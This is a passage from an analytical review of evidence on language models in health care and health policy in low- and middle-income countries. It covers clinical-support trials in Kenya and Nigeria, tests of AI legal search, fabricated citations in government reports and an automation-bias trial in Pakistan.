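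(102 ÷ 4,591) ÷ (94 ÷ 4,560) = 1.08

The adjusted figure allows for differences between clinics and between officers. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse the result:

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 40 failures in 1,000 patients (4%) | 20 in 400 (5%) |
| Clinic B | 4 in 400 (1%) | 15 in 1,000 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics | 44 in 1,400 (3.1%) | 35 in 1,400 (2.5%) |

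Patients did better with the tool in both clinics. But the combined figures make the tool look harmful because most patients with the tool attended Clinic A, where more treatments fail.

Something similar probably happened in the trial. It randomly assigned officers, not individual patients, to the two groups, so the patients at each clinic were split very unevenly. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 with it and 585 without. If clinics like Zimmerman had more failures for other reasons, such as sicker patients or more thorough reporting, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was.

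The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but it does not establish a benefit. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with a large reduction in the odds of failure or a small increase. In absolute terms, the best estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. The estimates favoured the tool in 14 of 16 clinics, but the statistical method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, which makes such agreement more likely.

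Michigan Public reported the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. Readers could easily think that treatment failed for fewer patients in the group with the tool, but it failed for slightly more.

The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. Its designers had planned to detect a drop in failures from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

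Two features of the trial may also have made the tool look less useful than it is. The trial began four days after the earlier rollout ended, in the same network, so some officers in the comparison group had probably used AI Consult for weeks. Korom and colleagues had found that officers with the tool gradually made fewer mistakes before any alert appeared, with the share of visits whose first check came back red falling from 45% to 35%. Officers who moved to the comparison group would have kept some of that skill. The trial also added no incentives to use the tool, whereas the larger effect in March occurred while Penda was coaching officers.

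Physicians reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits and again gave higher ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans of officers with AI Consult. But there was no clear difference in how often officers prescribed antibiotics correctly, avoided unnecessary malaria drugs or started treatment for high blood pressure. These comparisons involved far fewer patients, so they could have missed a real improvement. Another possibility is that the tool may have changed officers' notes more than the treatment they gave.

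### How officers responded to 1,000 red alerts

The same physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The physicians considered the officer's decision unjustified in 716 cases.

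In most of these 716 decisions, the officer must have failed to fully follow good advice. The officer followed the advice fully in at most 195 of them, which leaves at least 521 in which the officer did not. The advice was neutral or unsafe in at most 82 of those. So in at least 439 cases, the advice was sound and the physicians judged that the officer was wrong not to follow all of it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny, was therefore not the main problem with these alerts.

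Some officers may have had reasons that were missing from the notes, such as a patient who could not pay for a test. Others had recorded their reasons. One officer complained to Korom and colleagues that AI Consult gave red alerts for injections even after the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting everything.

### Questions from Rwandan community health workers

Rwanda has about 60,000 community health workers, who have narrow training and treat people close to home. Rutunda and colleagues asked 101 of them to record questions in Kinyarwanda based on typical patients, and collected 5,609 usable questions on subjects from malaria to family planning. Five models answered them, as did Rwandan general practitioners and senior nurses. Expert reviewers then rated the answers to 506 of the questions on 11 criteria, including safety and understanding of the local context, using a scale of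 1 to 5.

All five models scored higher than the clinicians on every criterion. Gemini 2 averaged 4.49 and GPT-4o 4.48. Gemini 2 scored an average of 0.83 points higher than the general practitioners. The clinicians wrote much shorter answers, which scored well for avoiding irrelevant material (4.02 for general practitioners) but poorly for leaving out important information (3.38). A health worker treating a sick child might well prefer a short answer, so the scores probably overstate how much more useful the models' answers were.

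Four of the models scored an average of 0.15 points lower in Kinyarwanda but still scored above the clinicians. The fifth, Meditron-70B, which was built for medicine, produced unusable answers in that language. The Kinyarwanda ratings covered a separate set of 105 questions, so part of the small drop may be due to the questions rather than the language.

Real use would be harder for the models, because a worker using a phone in a noisy house would not have the help these workers had. They had attended a day's training on how to describe a case fully, and linguists had corrected the transcripts. Nurses had also rejected 1,534 of the original 7,143 questions, for example because they gave too little information for a clinician to answer.

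The study also favoured the clinicians by having them stand in for an advice line that the workers do not have. Without a model, many of these workers would realistically have to decide alone. An answer from a model cost less than half a US cent, compared with $3.80 for a nurse's and $5.43 for a general practitioner's, though the clinicians' fees were probably above normal rates.

### Two Nigerian studies with different results

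The 36 doctors, nurses and community health workers in the Lagos study answered 15 questions from women twice, once with their usual resources and once with ChatGPT. The questions covered pregnancy, newborn babies, family planning and sexually transmitted infections. Four clinicians rated the 1,080 answers without knowing which ones had been written with ChatGPT. *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries* reports that the answers written with ChatGPT scored higher on all six measures, especially completeness and empathy, and that the gains were largest for nurses and community health workers.

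Safety ratings barely changed because they were already high. The health workers answered each question twice, which may also have improved their second answers, whichever method they used. Nobody in the study had to examine a patient, who might have left out the most important symptom.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a more demanding test in Kano, in northern Nigeria. At two private clinics in early 2025, 21 community health workers with three-year diplomas examined 660 patients. Each worker wrote a care plan, received a model's comments on it and revised it. A physician then examined the same patient independently and provided the treatment. Later, the physician compared the worker's two plans, which were not labelled as original or revised. Many patients also had laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia,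 so the researchers could check some decisions against test results as well as the physician's opinion.

After receiving the model's advice, the workers changed the prescription for 54% of patients. In 95% of visits, they said the model had helped them provide better care. The physicians who had examined the patients saw little improvement. They found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the revisions reduced this share by less than 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance. The share of plans that omitted a needed medicine fell from 38% to about 36%, while the number of tests the physicians considered useless rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

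The laboratory results were also mixed. The workers had ordered far too many malaria tests for the dry season, and after the model's comments they dropped 30 that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. For the positive one, the model had advised confirming malaria with a test before treating it, but the worker removed the test and kept the drug. The workers also added 27 tests for anaemia and found one more case. The revisions did not significantly improve how well treatments matched patients' illnesses.

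The advice itself is part of the explanation. The model suggested 3.8 changes per patient, and 53% of them would have brought the plan closer to the physician's. Workers followed about a third of the suggestions, and 58% of those brought the plan closer. Picking at random would have given about 53%, so the workers filtered out very little of the bad advice. GPT-5 classified the suggestions, and a plan that differs from the physician's is not always wrong, but the small difference between 53% and 58% is consistent with the physicians' own ratings.

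Three academic doctors read the notes of 59 of the patients and judged that the model's comments cut the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points, from 63%. The physicians who had met these patients saw a drop of only 4 points, which could be chance. The two groups disagreed mostly about high blood pressure, which the model often advised the workers to treat. The academics may have been right, since untreated high blood pressure causes damage over years, and a physician treating a patient's cough may give it too little weight. But the physicians may have known that a particular patient was unlikely to keep taking the tablets.

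In Kano, having doctors read notes without meeting the patients gave a much better result than examining the same people did. This matters for the Kenyan results because the favourable ratings of AI Consult all came from doctors who read notes and never met the patients.

The Kano study has its own limits. The workers knew that a physician would treat the patient, so they had less reason to take care. They said they would normally have referred 77% of these patients to a physician, which means many cases were beyond their usual work.

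### Compared with the care patients get now

These tools should be judged against existing care, which is often poor. In the safety review, the Kenyan doctors found a safety concern in 37% of the clinicians' notes written before the model gave any advice, and they rated the possible harm as severe or life-threatening in 9% of all records. A model that gives harmful advice in 8% of cases would be unacceptable compared with a careful specialist, but it could still help a tired clinician with no one to ask. Njeri told Michigan Public that her team may see five or six patients an hour, often without specialists to call on. She found the advice helpful about half the time and seldom wrong.

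Adding doctors to clinics would be better than giving health workers a model. Abaluck and colleagues cite a large randomised trial in Nigeria in which adding one doctor to a public clinic improved patients' health. No trial described here has found such an improvement from using a model. But clinics have few doctors to hire, because sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD.

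AI Consult is also cheap to run. In the trial, GPT-4o cost 4 US cents per patient, or $40 per 1,000 patients. If the best estimate of 5 fewer failures per 1,000 is correct, each failure prevented cost about $8. The true benefit could be zero, and the $8 excludes engineering, training and computers, but at this price the tool would not need a large effect to be worthwhile. Spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents per patient, nearly four times the cost of the model. Consultations were longer with AI Consult in the earlier study, but in the trial the median was 11 minutes in both groups.

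Clinics like Penda's have a reasonable case for using the tool while continuing to measure its effects. The case is weaker for the Kano workers, whose revised plans were barely better than their originals.

### Other clinics, rare harms and newer models

Penda's clinics are urban and private, with electronic records, laboratories, regular training and audits. Automatic reminders and other efforts to improve quality had already raised adherence to guidelines there from 40% to over 90%, according to Korom and colleagues. A rural public clinic might gain more because more of its care goes wrong. But it might gain nothing, because AI Consult needs typed notes and an internet connection, and advice to order a test is useless without a laboratory.

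None of the studies could detect a rare harm. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, concludes in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that clinics can integrate AI safely into their routine work. The trial recorded 33 hospital admissions and deaths, and reviewers attributed none to the tool. But finding none among 4,693 patients is compatible with a true rate as high as about 1 in 1,600. At that rate, about 250 patients would be seriously harmed across Penda's 400,000 visits a year. The trial paper warns against treating the lack of a difference as proof of safety.

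The models are also out of date, since the Lagos study used GPT-3.5 and the Penda studies used GPT-4o. Penda can put a newer model into AI Consult without redesigning the tool. Better advice would probably have helped in Kano, where nearly half of the suggestions did not bring the plan closer to the physician's. It would help less with the red alerts in Nairobi, where the advice was already sound in more than nine out of ten cases but officers followed it fully in only two out of ten.

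## Ministries and planners using models for law, figures and documents

When a model gives a clinical officer bad advice, the harm usually stops at one patient, whom the officer can examine before acting. A planner has no patient to check the advice against, so a misstated quarantine law or a wrong count of children can affect a whole district before anyone notices. The possible benefit is also larger, since one good answer can improve services for thousands of people.

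Planners mostly want a model to find a law, supply a figure or draft a document. Researchers have tested legal search on a large scale, though with a 2024 tool. They have also tested how well models recall figures, but no one has studied what planners do with those figures. Most of the evidence on drafting comes from journalists who found something wrong.

### The case for using models in planning

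In *Do ChatGPT and Other Artificial Intelligence Bots Have Applications in Health Policy-Making?*, Morita, Abhari and Kaur (2023) suggested that chatbots could summarise policies in plain language, evaluate a national anti-smoking campaign or recommend how to distribute medical supplies in an emergency. They stressed that these were possible future uses that nobody had yet shown to work.

WHO's discussion paper *Artificial intelligence and evidence-informed policy* (2026) makes a fuller case, organized by stage of policymaking. While officials are still defining the problem, software can combine disease reports with weather and travel data to warn of an outbreak earlier. When they compare responses, it can simulate the effect of a vaccination campaign or a travel restriction and speed up the slow parts of a systematic review, such as searching for and screening studies. Once a policy is running,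 it can sort through comments from patients and the public.

Help with reviews is probably the most valuable of these for a small ministry. A planning unit with three staff can't read 2,000 abstracts in a week, but a model could sort them and leave the staff to read the fifty that look relevant. Otherwise, the unit would most likely decide without a review.

Some of WHO's other examples have little to do with language models. Outbreak forecasts, for instance, generally come from statistical models built for that purpose, so their successes are not evidence that a chatbot can state a country's quarantine law correctly. WHO calls the broader usefulness of AI in policy-making uncertain and notes that research on policy has lagged behind research on clinical care. It warns that language models fabricate information, that models developed where data are plentiful may be inaccurate where data are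 scarce, and that officials who rely on models may lose the ability to challenge them. It advises treating a model's findings as provisional, with people still framing the question and judging the evidence.

Researchers and managers are already using AI without waiting for better evidence. The WHO-hosted Alliance for Health Policy and Systems Research's *Artificial intelligence for health policy and systems research* (2026) describes a February 2026 webinar on these uses, which ranged from evidence reviews to managing national health systems.

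### Vaccination law in 194 countries

A team at Georgetown University in the United States keeps a database of health laws from around the world. The team's experts built it by hand, often by searching legal gazettes. In *Evaluating generative artificial intelligence's limitations in health policy identification and interpretation*, Wilson, Weets and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could have done the same work. They used Perplexity Pro in August and September 2024. This product searches the web and writes an answer with links to its sources.

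The first part of the test covered each country's powers to require routine vaccination of children and to require vaccination in an emergency. A researcher asked the tool up to three set questions in English about each power, stopping when it named a specific law. If the tool's answer differed from the experts' answer, an independent researcher decided which was right.

The main measure was concordance, the share of questions on which the tool's answer matched the experts' answer:

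concordance = matching answers ÷ all answers × 100

The tool matched the experts on 303 of 388 answers, or 78%. (The paper prints 302, but its percentages fit only 303.) In 157 of those matches, both sides had found no law. A tool can get "no law" right by accident, because a bad search also finds nothing. Wilson and colleagues therefore recalculated concordance without these answers. In the remaining 231, the tool, the experts or both had found a law, and the tool matched the experts on 146, or 63%.

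In WHO's African region, excluding the answers where both the tool and the experts found no law lowers the match rate from 76% to 45%. The region has 47 countries, so there were 94 answers, and the tool matched the experts on 71. In 52 of those 71, both had found no law, which leaves 19 matches in 42 answers. The paper gives only percentages for the regions, but they are precise enough to recover the counts.

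| WHO region | Matches among all answers | Matches after removing agreed "no law" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Western Pacific | 47 of 54 (87%) | 21 of 28 (75%) |
| Europe | 90 of 108 (83%) | 50 of 68 (74%) |
| Americas | 55 of 70 (79%) | 38 of 53 (72%) |
| Africa | 71 of 94 (76%) | 19 of 42 (45%) |
| Eastern Mediterranean | 27 of 42 (64%) | 13 of 28 (46%) |
| South-East Asia | 13 of 20 (65%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |

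The lower figures somewhat understate the tool's performance. The step removes only agreements, so it can never raise a score, and it lowers the score most where few countries have such laws. Planners can also need to know that a country has no law. Someone asking about an African country picked at random could expect the tool to match the experts about three times in four. But planners whose country has a vaccination law, who have the most to lose from a wrong answer, should expect a rate closer to the 45%.

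The South-East Asian figure is based on only 12 answers, so one more match would have raised it from 42% to 50%. The overall gap is more reliable. The three lowest regions together had 37 matches in 82 answers (45%), compared with 109 in 149 (73%) for the other three.

A few of the mismatches arose because the tool found five laws that the experts had missed, four of them on emergency vaccination.

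Wilson and colleagues suggest two reasons for the regional gap besides language. The tool rarely cited legal gazettes, where the experts had often found the laws of the lowest-scoring regions. It also had trouble finding health rules inside laws on other subjects. For example, many countries in the Eastern Mediterranean region put childhood vaccination in their laws on children's rights, so a search for public health law can easily miss it.

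### Quarantine law and the details inside it

The second part of the test required the tool to interpret laws as well as find them. For each country, the tool had to answer eight questions about isolating sick people and quarantining their contacts. The questions covered which law applied, which level of government could use it, what the penalties were and whether the power was limited to listed diseases.

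Concordance was 67%, or 1,040 of 1,552 answers. It was again lowest in the African region (57%) and the Eastern Mediterranean (60%), and highest in the Western Pacific (92%). But it was slightly lower in Europe (67%) than in South-East Asia (71%), so a country's wealth does not explain the whole pattern. The tool did worst on penalties and lists of diseases, which required a close reading of the law.

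The 512 mismatches were of three kinds:

| Type of mismatch | Answers | Share of mismatches | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool missed information the experts had | 337 | 66% | 22% |
| Tool gave wrong information | 138 | 27% | 9% |
| Tool found information the experts had missed | 37 | 7% | 2% |

Incomplete answers are a risk in addition to the 9% of answers that were wrong, because a planner may not be able to tell whether a detail was left out or does not exist. For example, a health officer might ask about the penalty for breaking isolation and get an answer that describes the law without mentioning one. The officer may well conclude that there is no penalty, even if a later amendment introduced a fine.

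The tool also named quarantine laws for Moldova, Italy and Guatemala that the experts could not find anywhere, including in the sources it cited. For Moldova, it named "General Hygiene Law No. 1593". Turkey has a law with that name and number, so the tool had probably attributed a real law to the wrong country. Such an error is hard to spot because a quick search for the title would find a real law.

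### English-language law and other languages

Wilson and colleagues suspected that the tool did well in the Western Pacific because many countries there publish their laws in English. In 82% of answers for the 61 countries with laws in English, the tool matched the experts or found more than they had. The figure for the other 133 countries was 64%.

Among the UN's official languages, concordance was lowest for countries that use French, at 47%. It was 58% for Spanish, 63% for Arabic, 68% for Russian and 80% for English. It was 100% for Chinese, but that group included only China and Singapore. The French result matters most for LMICs because French is the language of law in much of West and Central Africa.

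French itself may not be the cause of the low score. Every question was in English, and a planner in Senegal who asked in French might get a better answer. Countries with French-language law may also put fewer of their gazettes online. There is plenty of French text for training a model, so a score that low suggests a problem other than the language, possibly that the tool never found the documents.

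### How much help the tool had

An ordinary user would probably have got worse answers than the Georgetown team did, because the researchers knew beforehand what a good answer looked like, and a planner usually doesn't. When asked about isolation, the tool tended to return only temporary COVID-19 rules, and for nearly every country the researcher had to tell it to exclude them. When it relied on poor sources, the researcher repeated the question and asked for peer-reviewed ones. The team also found that using the word "law" in questions worked much better than "legally-enforceable policy".

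The tool also had some access to the answers. In 139 of the 1,552 quarantine answers (9%), it cited the Georgetown team's published work as a main source. When the researchers told it to leave that work out, the answer changed significantly in 49 cases. Even if all 49 had counted as matches only because of the team's work, concordance would fall by 3 percentage points, so this doesn't undermine the result. But the tool may also have used the team's work without citing it. In the 139 answers that did cite it, the tool was partly repeating research that people had already done by hand, and no such research exists for many questions about health law.

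The tool cut data collection from 16 weeks to 2 for vaccination law, and from 40 weeks to 4 for quarantine law. The Georgetown team could compare each answer with a database it already had. A ministry without one would save less time, because it would have to check the answers against the laws themselves.

Wilson and colleagues concluded that the tool was useful as a second reviewer, to catch laws that people had missed, but that nobody should rely on it to interpret quarantine law. Using it second suits a university team with experts to do the first review. A ministry with one overworked lawyer would probably have to use the tool first, asking it for the name of a law and then reading that law in the gazette. This is reasonable because a law is much quicker to find when you know its title. But if the tool reports that no law exists, the lawyer has no title to look up and still has to search.

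### Newer tools for reading laws

Current models search better and read longer documents than Perplexity's 2024 product, but nobody appears to have repeated the Georgetown test with them on a similar scale. The 2026 test on Colombian law is newer, but it used multiple-choice questions, and answering those is easier than finding an amendment in a scanned gazette.

Some newer projects give the model the relevant laws or policies instead of having it search for them. AMR-Policy GPT answers from a collection of national policies on drug-resistant infections. The United Nations University is building a free collection of laws on health data, with LMICs particularly in mind. According to UNU Campus Computing Centre's *Mapping the Global Landscape*, a model uses each country's documents to answer 50 questions, such as whether the law protects informed consent, and supports each finding with text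 from the law. Specialists then check the findings. A manual assessment of one country can take weeks, but the developers expect the model to take hours.

The developers make a good case for using the model in LMICs. A health ministry official with a small budget cannot commission a six-month study comparing the country's laws with international principles, so without the model there may be no comparison. Each finding also comes with the text it is based on, so the official can check it without reading the whole law.

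The developers admit that poor scans and unofficial translations cause errors, and that a model can misread old-fashioned legal language in a way that sounds right. To catch errors, the model gives each finding a confidence score, and people review the uncertain ones. Researchers can also run several companies' models and place more trust in findings that the models agree on. But a model can be confident and wrong, in which case the software would not flag the finding. Agreement can also mislead, because in the Colombian test, models that got a legal question wrong usually chose the same wrong answer. The developers have not published any accuracy figures, so it is too early to know how much these weaknesses matter.

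### A wrong number in a vaccine order

Even the strongest models got most Nigerian national statistics wrong, and district figures are probably harder still, since they appear in even less text. The following invented example shows what such an error could do.

A planner has to order enough measles vaccine to give a first dose to 90% of the children under one in a district. Each vial holds ten doses, and nurses have to throw away whatever is left some hours after opening it, so the planner expects to waste a quarter of the vaccine. The calculation is:

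doses to order = children under one × 0.90 ÷ 0.75

The district has 10,000 children under one. The planner asks a model, which answers 8,000.

| | With the true number | With the model's number |
|---|---|---|
| Children under one | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Children to vaccinate | 9,000 | 7,200 |
| Doses to order | 12,000 | 9,600 |

The order is short by 2,400 doses, enough to vaccinate 1,800 children. If the clinics use the vaccine at the planned rate from January, they will run out in October. An emergency delivery could reach some of the remaining children, but the others would be unprotected if measles reached them first.

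The same wrong number can also hide the shortage. At the end of the year, the planner divides the 7,200 vaccinated children by the model's figure of 8,000 and reports that the district reached its 90% target, when true coverage is 72%.

The model's figure could be real but outdated, taken from a census twelve years earlier, when the district had 8,000 children under one. Growth of 1.9% a year would have raised that number to 10,000 since then.

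The planner could catch the error before placing the order by checking clinic records. If nurses gave 8,700 first doses last year, there are unlikely to be only 8,000 children this year. Clinic tallies can be inflated too, but a contradiction this large should at least prompt a call to the statistics office. A 25% reserve on every order would prevent a shortage even if the planner missed the error, because the mistaken order would rise from 9,600 doses to 12,000. The clinics would then vaccinate 9,000 children out of a supposed 8,000, and the planner would see from the reported coverage of 113% that the population figure was wrong.

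Asking the model instead of repeating last year's order made no difference if that order used the same old census, but it led to a worse order if last year's was for 11,500 doses, based on what the clinics had used.

Planners can use a model more safely here by giving it the population figure from the statistics office's latest projection and having it do the arithmetic and show each step. The model could also compare the result with last year's doses and flag anything odd. No one seems to have documented a real vaccine order that went wrong because of a model's figure, but such a case would be hard to document because order forms rarely record where a number came from.

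### South Africa's draft AI policy

Documents provide better evidence, because anyone can look up their references. On 10 April 2026, South Africa's communications department published a draft national AI policy for public comment, after the Cabinet had approved its release. The draft proposed several new bodies to regulate AI, and one of its themes was human control of the technology.

Reporters from the news site News24 checked the 67 references in the government's draft AI policy with help from Johan Fourie, an economic historian at Stellenbosch University. *Govt’s draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026) reports that at least six were made up. One was an article on legal frameworks for AI, supposedly from the *South African Journal of Philosophy*. The journal is real, but its managing editor, Dominic Griffiths, told the reporters that it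 had never published the article or anyone with the first author's surname. Another reference named a journal that does not seem to exist.

The six invented references are 9% of the 67, but some of the 67 were not academic articles, so the invented share of the academic references must be higher. The reporters could not establish the full number. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who has built software to find invented citations, separately flagged at least four in the draft, according to the technology blog Techdirt.

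The department first told News24 that these were "minor referencing discrepancies" that did not affect the substance of the policy. Its minister, Solly Malatsi, disagreed and withdrew the draft on 26 April, 16 days after its publication. *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), from the government news agency SAnews, quotes him as saying that the most plausible explanation was that AI-generated citations "were included without proper verification". BusinessTech's *Officials suspended over fake AI sources in government policy* reports that the department later suspended two people while it investigated.

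The department told News24 that it had started work on the draft in 2024 and gone through many versions, with advice from experts and industry. Malatsi said in September that his side had given very robust feedback from the first draft onwards, according to Schutters (2026), in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*. His explanation of what went wrong is the headline of an article by Whitehead (2026), *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*. Several rounds of review can miss an invented reference if every reviewer reads the argument and assumes that somebody else has checked the sources.

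Looking up all 67 references would have taken an hour or two. The department now has to get a new draft to the Cabinet by March 2027, a year after the Cabinet approved the first one. Public comment will come only after that, according to *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026). The department withdrew the policy before adopting it, so the main harm is probably this delay, along with the loss of trust in whatever the department publishes next.

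The same problem was found in a second South African policy within days. News24 alerted the Department of Home Affairs to made-up references in a white paper on citizenship and immigration that the Cabinet had recently approved, according to Legalbrief's *Officials suspended over AI hallucinations in policy paper* (2026). The department moved to suspend two senior officials and hired a law firm to review every policy document it had produced since 30 November 2022, as it announced in *Home Affairs suspends two officials over use of AI “hallucinations”*. Few governments have reviewed their older documents this way, so nobody knows how many other documents contain invented references.

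### Newfoundland's health workforce plan

South Africa is a middle-income country, but its draft was about AI, not health. The best-documented health case comes from a rich country, Canada. In May 2025, the province of Newfoundland and Labrador, which was short of nurses and doctors, published a 526-page plan for recruiting and keeping health workers. It had paid the consulting firm Deloitte nearly 1.6 million Canadian dollars for the plan, which made more than 100 recommendations for particular occupations.

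Six months later, a local news outlet found that the plan cited research papers that do not exist (The Independent, *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I*). Canadian HR Reporter's *AI errors* reports at least four. One citation named Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing researcher in Nova Scotia, as an author. She told The Independent that the paper did not exist and that she had worked with only three of the six other people listed as authors.

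The plan had only four false citations in 526 pages, but Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, notes that it used made-up papers to draw conclusions about cost-effectiveness. A planner choosing between, say, a bonus for rural nurses and more virtual appointments would want estimates of what each costs and achieves. If the paper behind one of those estimates does not exist, the planner can't tell whether the estimate has any basis.

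Deloitte Canada said that it had used AI only to support a small number of research citations, that the corrections did not affect the findings, and that it stood by its recommendations. This could be true, since a consultant may reach a sound conclusion from real evidence and then ask a model for a reference. But this is a poor way to work, because a writer who looks for a paper to support a conclusion is unlikely to notice papers that contradict it.

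A similar case in the United States suggests that corrections are sometimes substantive. In May 2025, the government published a report on children's health, *Make America Healthy Again*, with at least seven problematic citations, some of them to papers that do not exist. The White House called these formatting issues. Tuquero (2025) compared the original and corrected versions for the fact-checking site PolitiFact and found that the government had replaced the fake citations with real sources and, in some places, changed how it presented the findings.

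In Newfoundland, Deloitte issued a corrected plan, and the province now requires companies bidding for its contracts to disclose all intended uses of AI, according to Rest of World, a news site on technology outside the West. The province's accounting regulator opened an investigation after a resident complained. It later said it would not investigate, according to FIPA, a Canadian freedom-of-information group.

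### Health policy in poorer countries

No health ministry in an LMIC appears to have been publicly caught issuing a policy with invented references. The closest case is *Nourishing Tomorrow*, a World Bank report on obesity in South Asia published in March 2025. The report offered LMICs advice on health policy, though no government had adopted it.

Muhammad Azam, an academic at Government College University Lahore, heard about a World Bank report in a WhatsApp group for sports scientists in Pakistan, where another member had pointed out that it cited publications Azam already knew to be suspect. He checked it and found several problematic references. Retraction Watch, a site that covers errors and fraud in research, then looked up 148 references to academic articles and found that 14 of the articles did not exist (*World Bank report ‘removed for review’ of nonexistent references*, 2025). It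 also tried 32 of the report's 218 references to other documents, such as news articles and policy papers, and could not find or verify at least 14. This second result is weaker evidence that references were invented, because government and news websites often move or delete pages.

The World Bank removed the report for review after Retraction Watch sent the Bank the evidence. By then people had downloaded it 133 times. The Bank did not explain how it reviews its reports, and the four authors did not explain where the references came from. Nobody has established that the authors used a language model, though invented references are a common sign of its use.

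| Document | False references found | Who found them |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa's draft AI policy | At least 6 of 67 | News24 reporters and an economic historian |
| Newfoundland's health workforce plan | At least 4 | The Independent, a local news outlet |
| US report on children's health | At least 7 problematic | Reporters at the news site NOTUS |
| World Bank report on obesity in South Asia | 14 of 148 academic references | An academic in Lahore, then Retraction Watch |

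In all four cases, people outside the organisation found the errors after publication. No case is known from an LMIC health ministry, but that is only weak evidence that there have been none. To find such errors, a reporter or academic has to obtain the document, have a reason to doubt it and spend an afternoon looking up the titles it cites. A malaria strategy sent to district offices as a printed booklet may never reach such a person.

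## Why an error does more harm where checking is scarce

The reporters who found invented references in South Africa's draft policy had the document, an expert to call and time to look up titles. A nurse who gets a wrong dose from a model may have none of these, so an error could do more harm in her clinic. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Historical Health Crisis Knowledge in Resource-Limited Settings* (Hasan, 2026), the study of Bangladesh's outbreaks, makes this argument but does not test it. A direct test would have to follow one model's errors through two health systems and count how many errors people caught in each. Nobody appears to have run one, so the claim rests on simple arithmetic and on separate evidence about its parts.

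### The arithmetic of uncaught errors

The harm from a model's errors is roughly five numbers multiplied together:

expected harm = questions × error rate × share not caught × share acted on × harm per case

In an invented example, health workers in each of two districts ask a model 1,000 questions a month, and it answers 10% of them wrongly. Checks by colleagues and against guidelines catch 90% of the wrong answers in District A and 40% in District B. In both districts, workers act on half of the uncaught errors, and one in ten of those actions seriously harms a patient.

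| Per month | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong answers nobody catches | 10 | 60 |
| Uncaught errors acted on | 5 | 30 |
| Patients seriously harmed | 0.5 | 3 |

District A catches 90% of the model's errors and District B catches 40%, so six times as many errors get through in District B. This ratio is the same at any error rate. If the model were wrong 2% of the time, 2 errors per 1,000 answers would get through in District A and 12 in District B. To bring District B down to District A's current level by improving the model alone, its developer would have to cut the error rate from 10% to about 1.7%.

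If two independent checks each catch 60% of errors, the first misses 40 out of 100 and the second catches 24 of those, so 16 get through. If the second check is instead another model that repeats half of the 40 missed errors, it cannot flag those 20 because it would have given the same answer. It catches 60% of the other 20, or 12, so 28 errors get through. The second model is still worth having, but it catches only half as many errors as an independent check would.

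The formula is crude because its five numbers affect one another. People may check less carefully after a model has been right many times, so a better model could lower the catch rate. The easiest errors to catch are often the least dangerous, like the answer about Parkinson's disease to a question about the heart, so a reviewer who catches 90% of all errors could still miss every dangerous one.

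The catch rates here are invented because hardly any real ones are available. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that before adopting a model, every health facility record its clinicians' unaided answers and the model's answers on the same cases. They know of no facility that has published such a comparison.

### Planted errors in a Pakistani trial

Automation bias makes people less likely to catch an error, even when they know enough to spot it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that tried to measure this bias between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

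Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients, using ordinary references and, if they wished, recommendations from GPT-4o. The researchers left the recommendations unchanged for 22 physicians and inserted clinically significant errors into three of the six for the other 22. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for naming plausible diagnoses, giving evidence for and against each one, choosing the best diagnosis and proposing sensible next steps. Three other physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each came from.

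The group with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average and the group with planted errors scored 73.3%, a gap of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment, with a plausible range of 8.3 to 19.7. The top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% in the group with planted errors.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation because only half of the second group's cases contained a planted error. If both groups did equally well on the unaltered cases, physicians in the second group got about 38% of the altered cases wrong, compared with about 10% of the unaltered ones.

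The trial cannot show that the whole gap came from physicians being misled, because no group worked without the model. A physician who sensibly ignored a flawed recommendation would still tend to score below one who had received a good recommendation, just for lack of help. A companion trial with 58 Pakistani physicians, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, suggests that such help matters. Those who could use a model scored 71.4%, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. Comparing the two trials is risky because their cases may have differed, but the physicians who got bad advice in half their cases scored 73.3%, quite possibly better than they would have done with no model.

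The trial also did not compare countries. Every participant worked in Pakistan, so the results are not evidence that Pakistani physicians defer to models more than Canadian ones do, or that the same error harms more patients in Lahore than in Toronto. The results also don't show whether the 20 hours of training helped, because every participant received it. Participants had no patient to examine and no laboratory result that might have contradicted the model. Half of the cases contained errors, far more than a clinic should expect, and errors that researchers write may be easier or harder to spot than a model's own.

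### Who defers, and when

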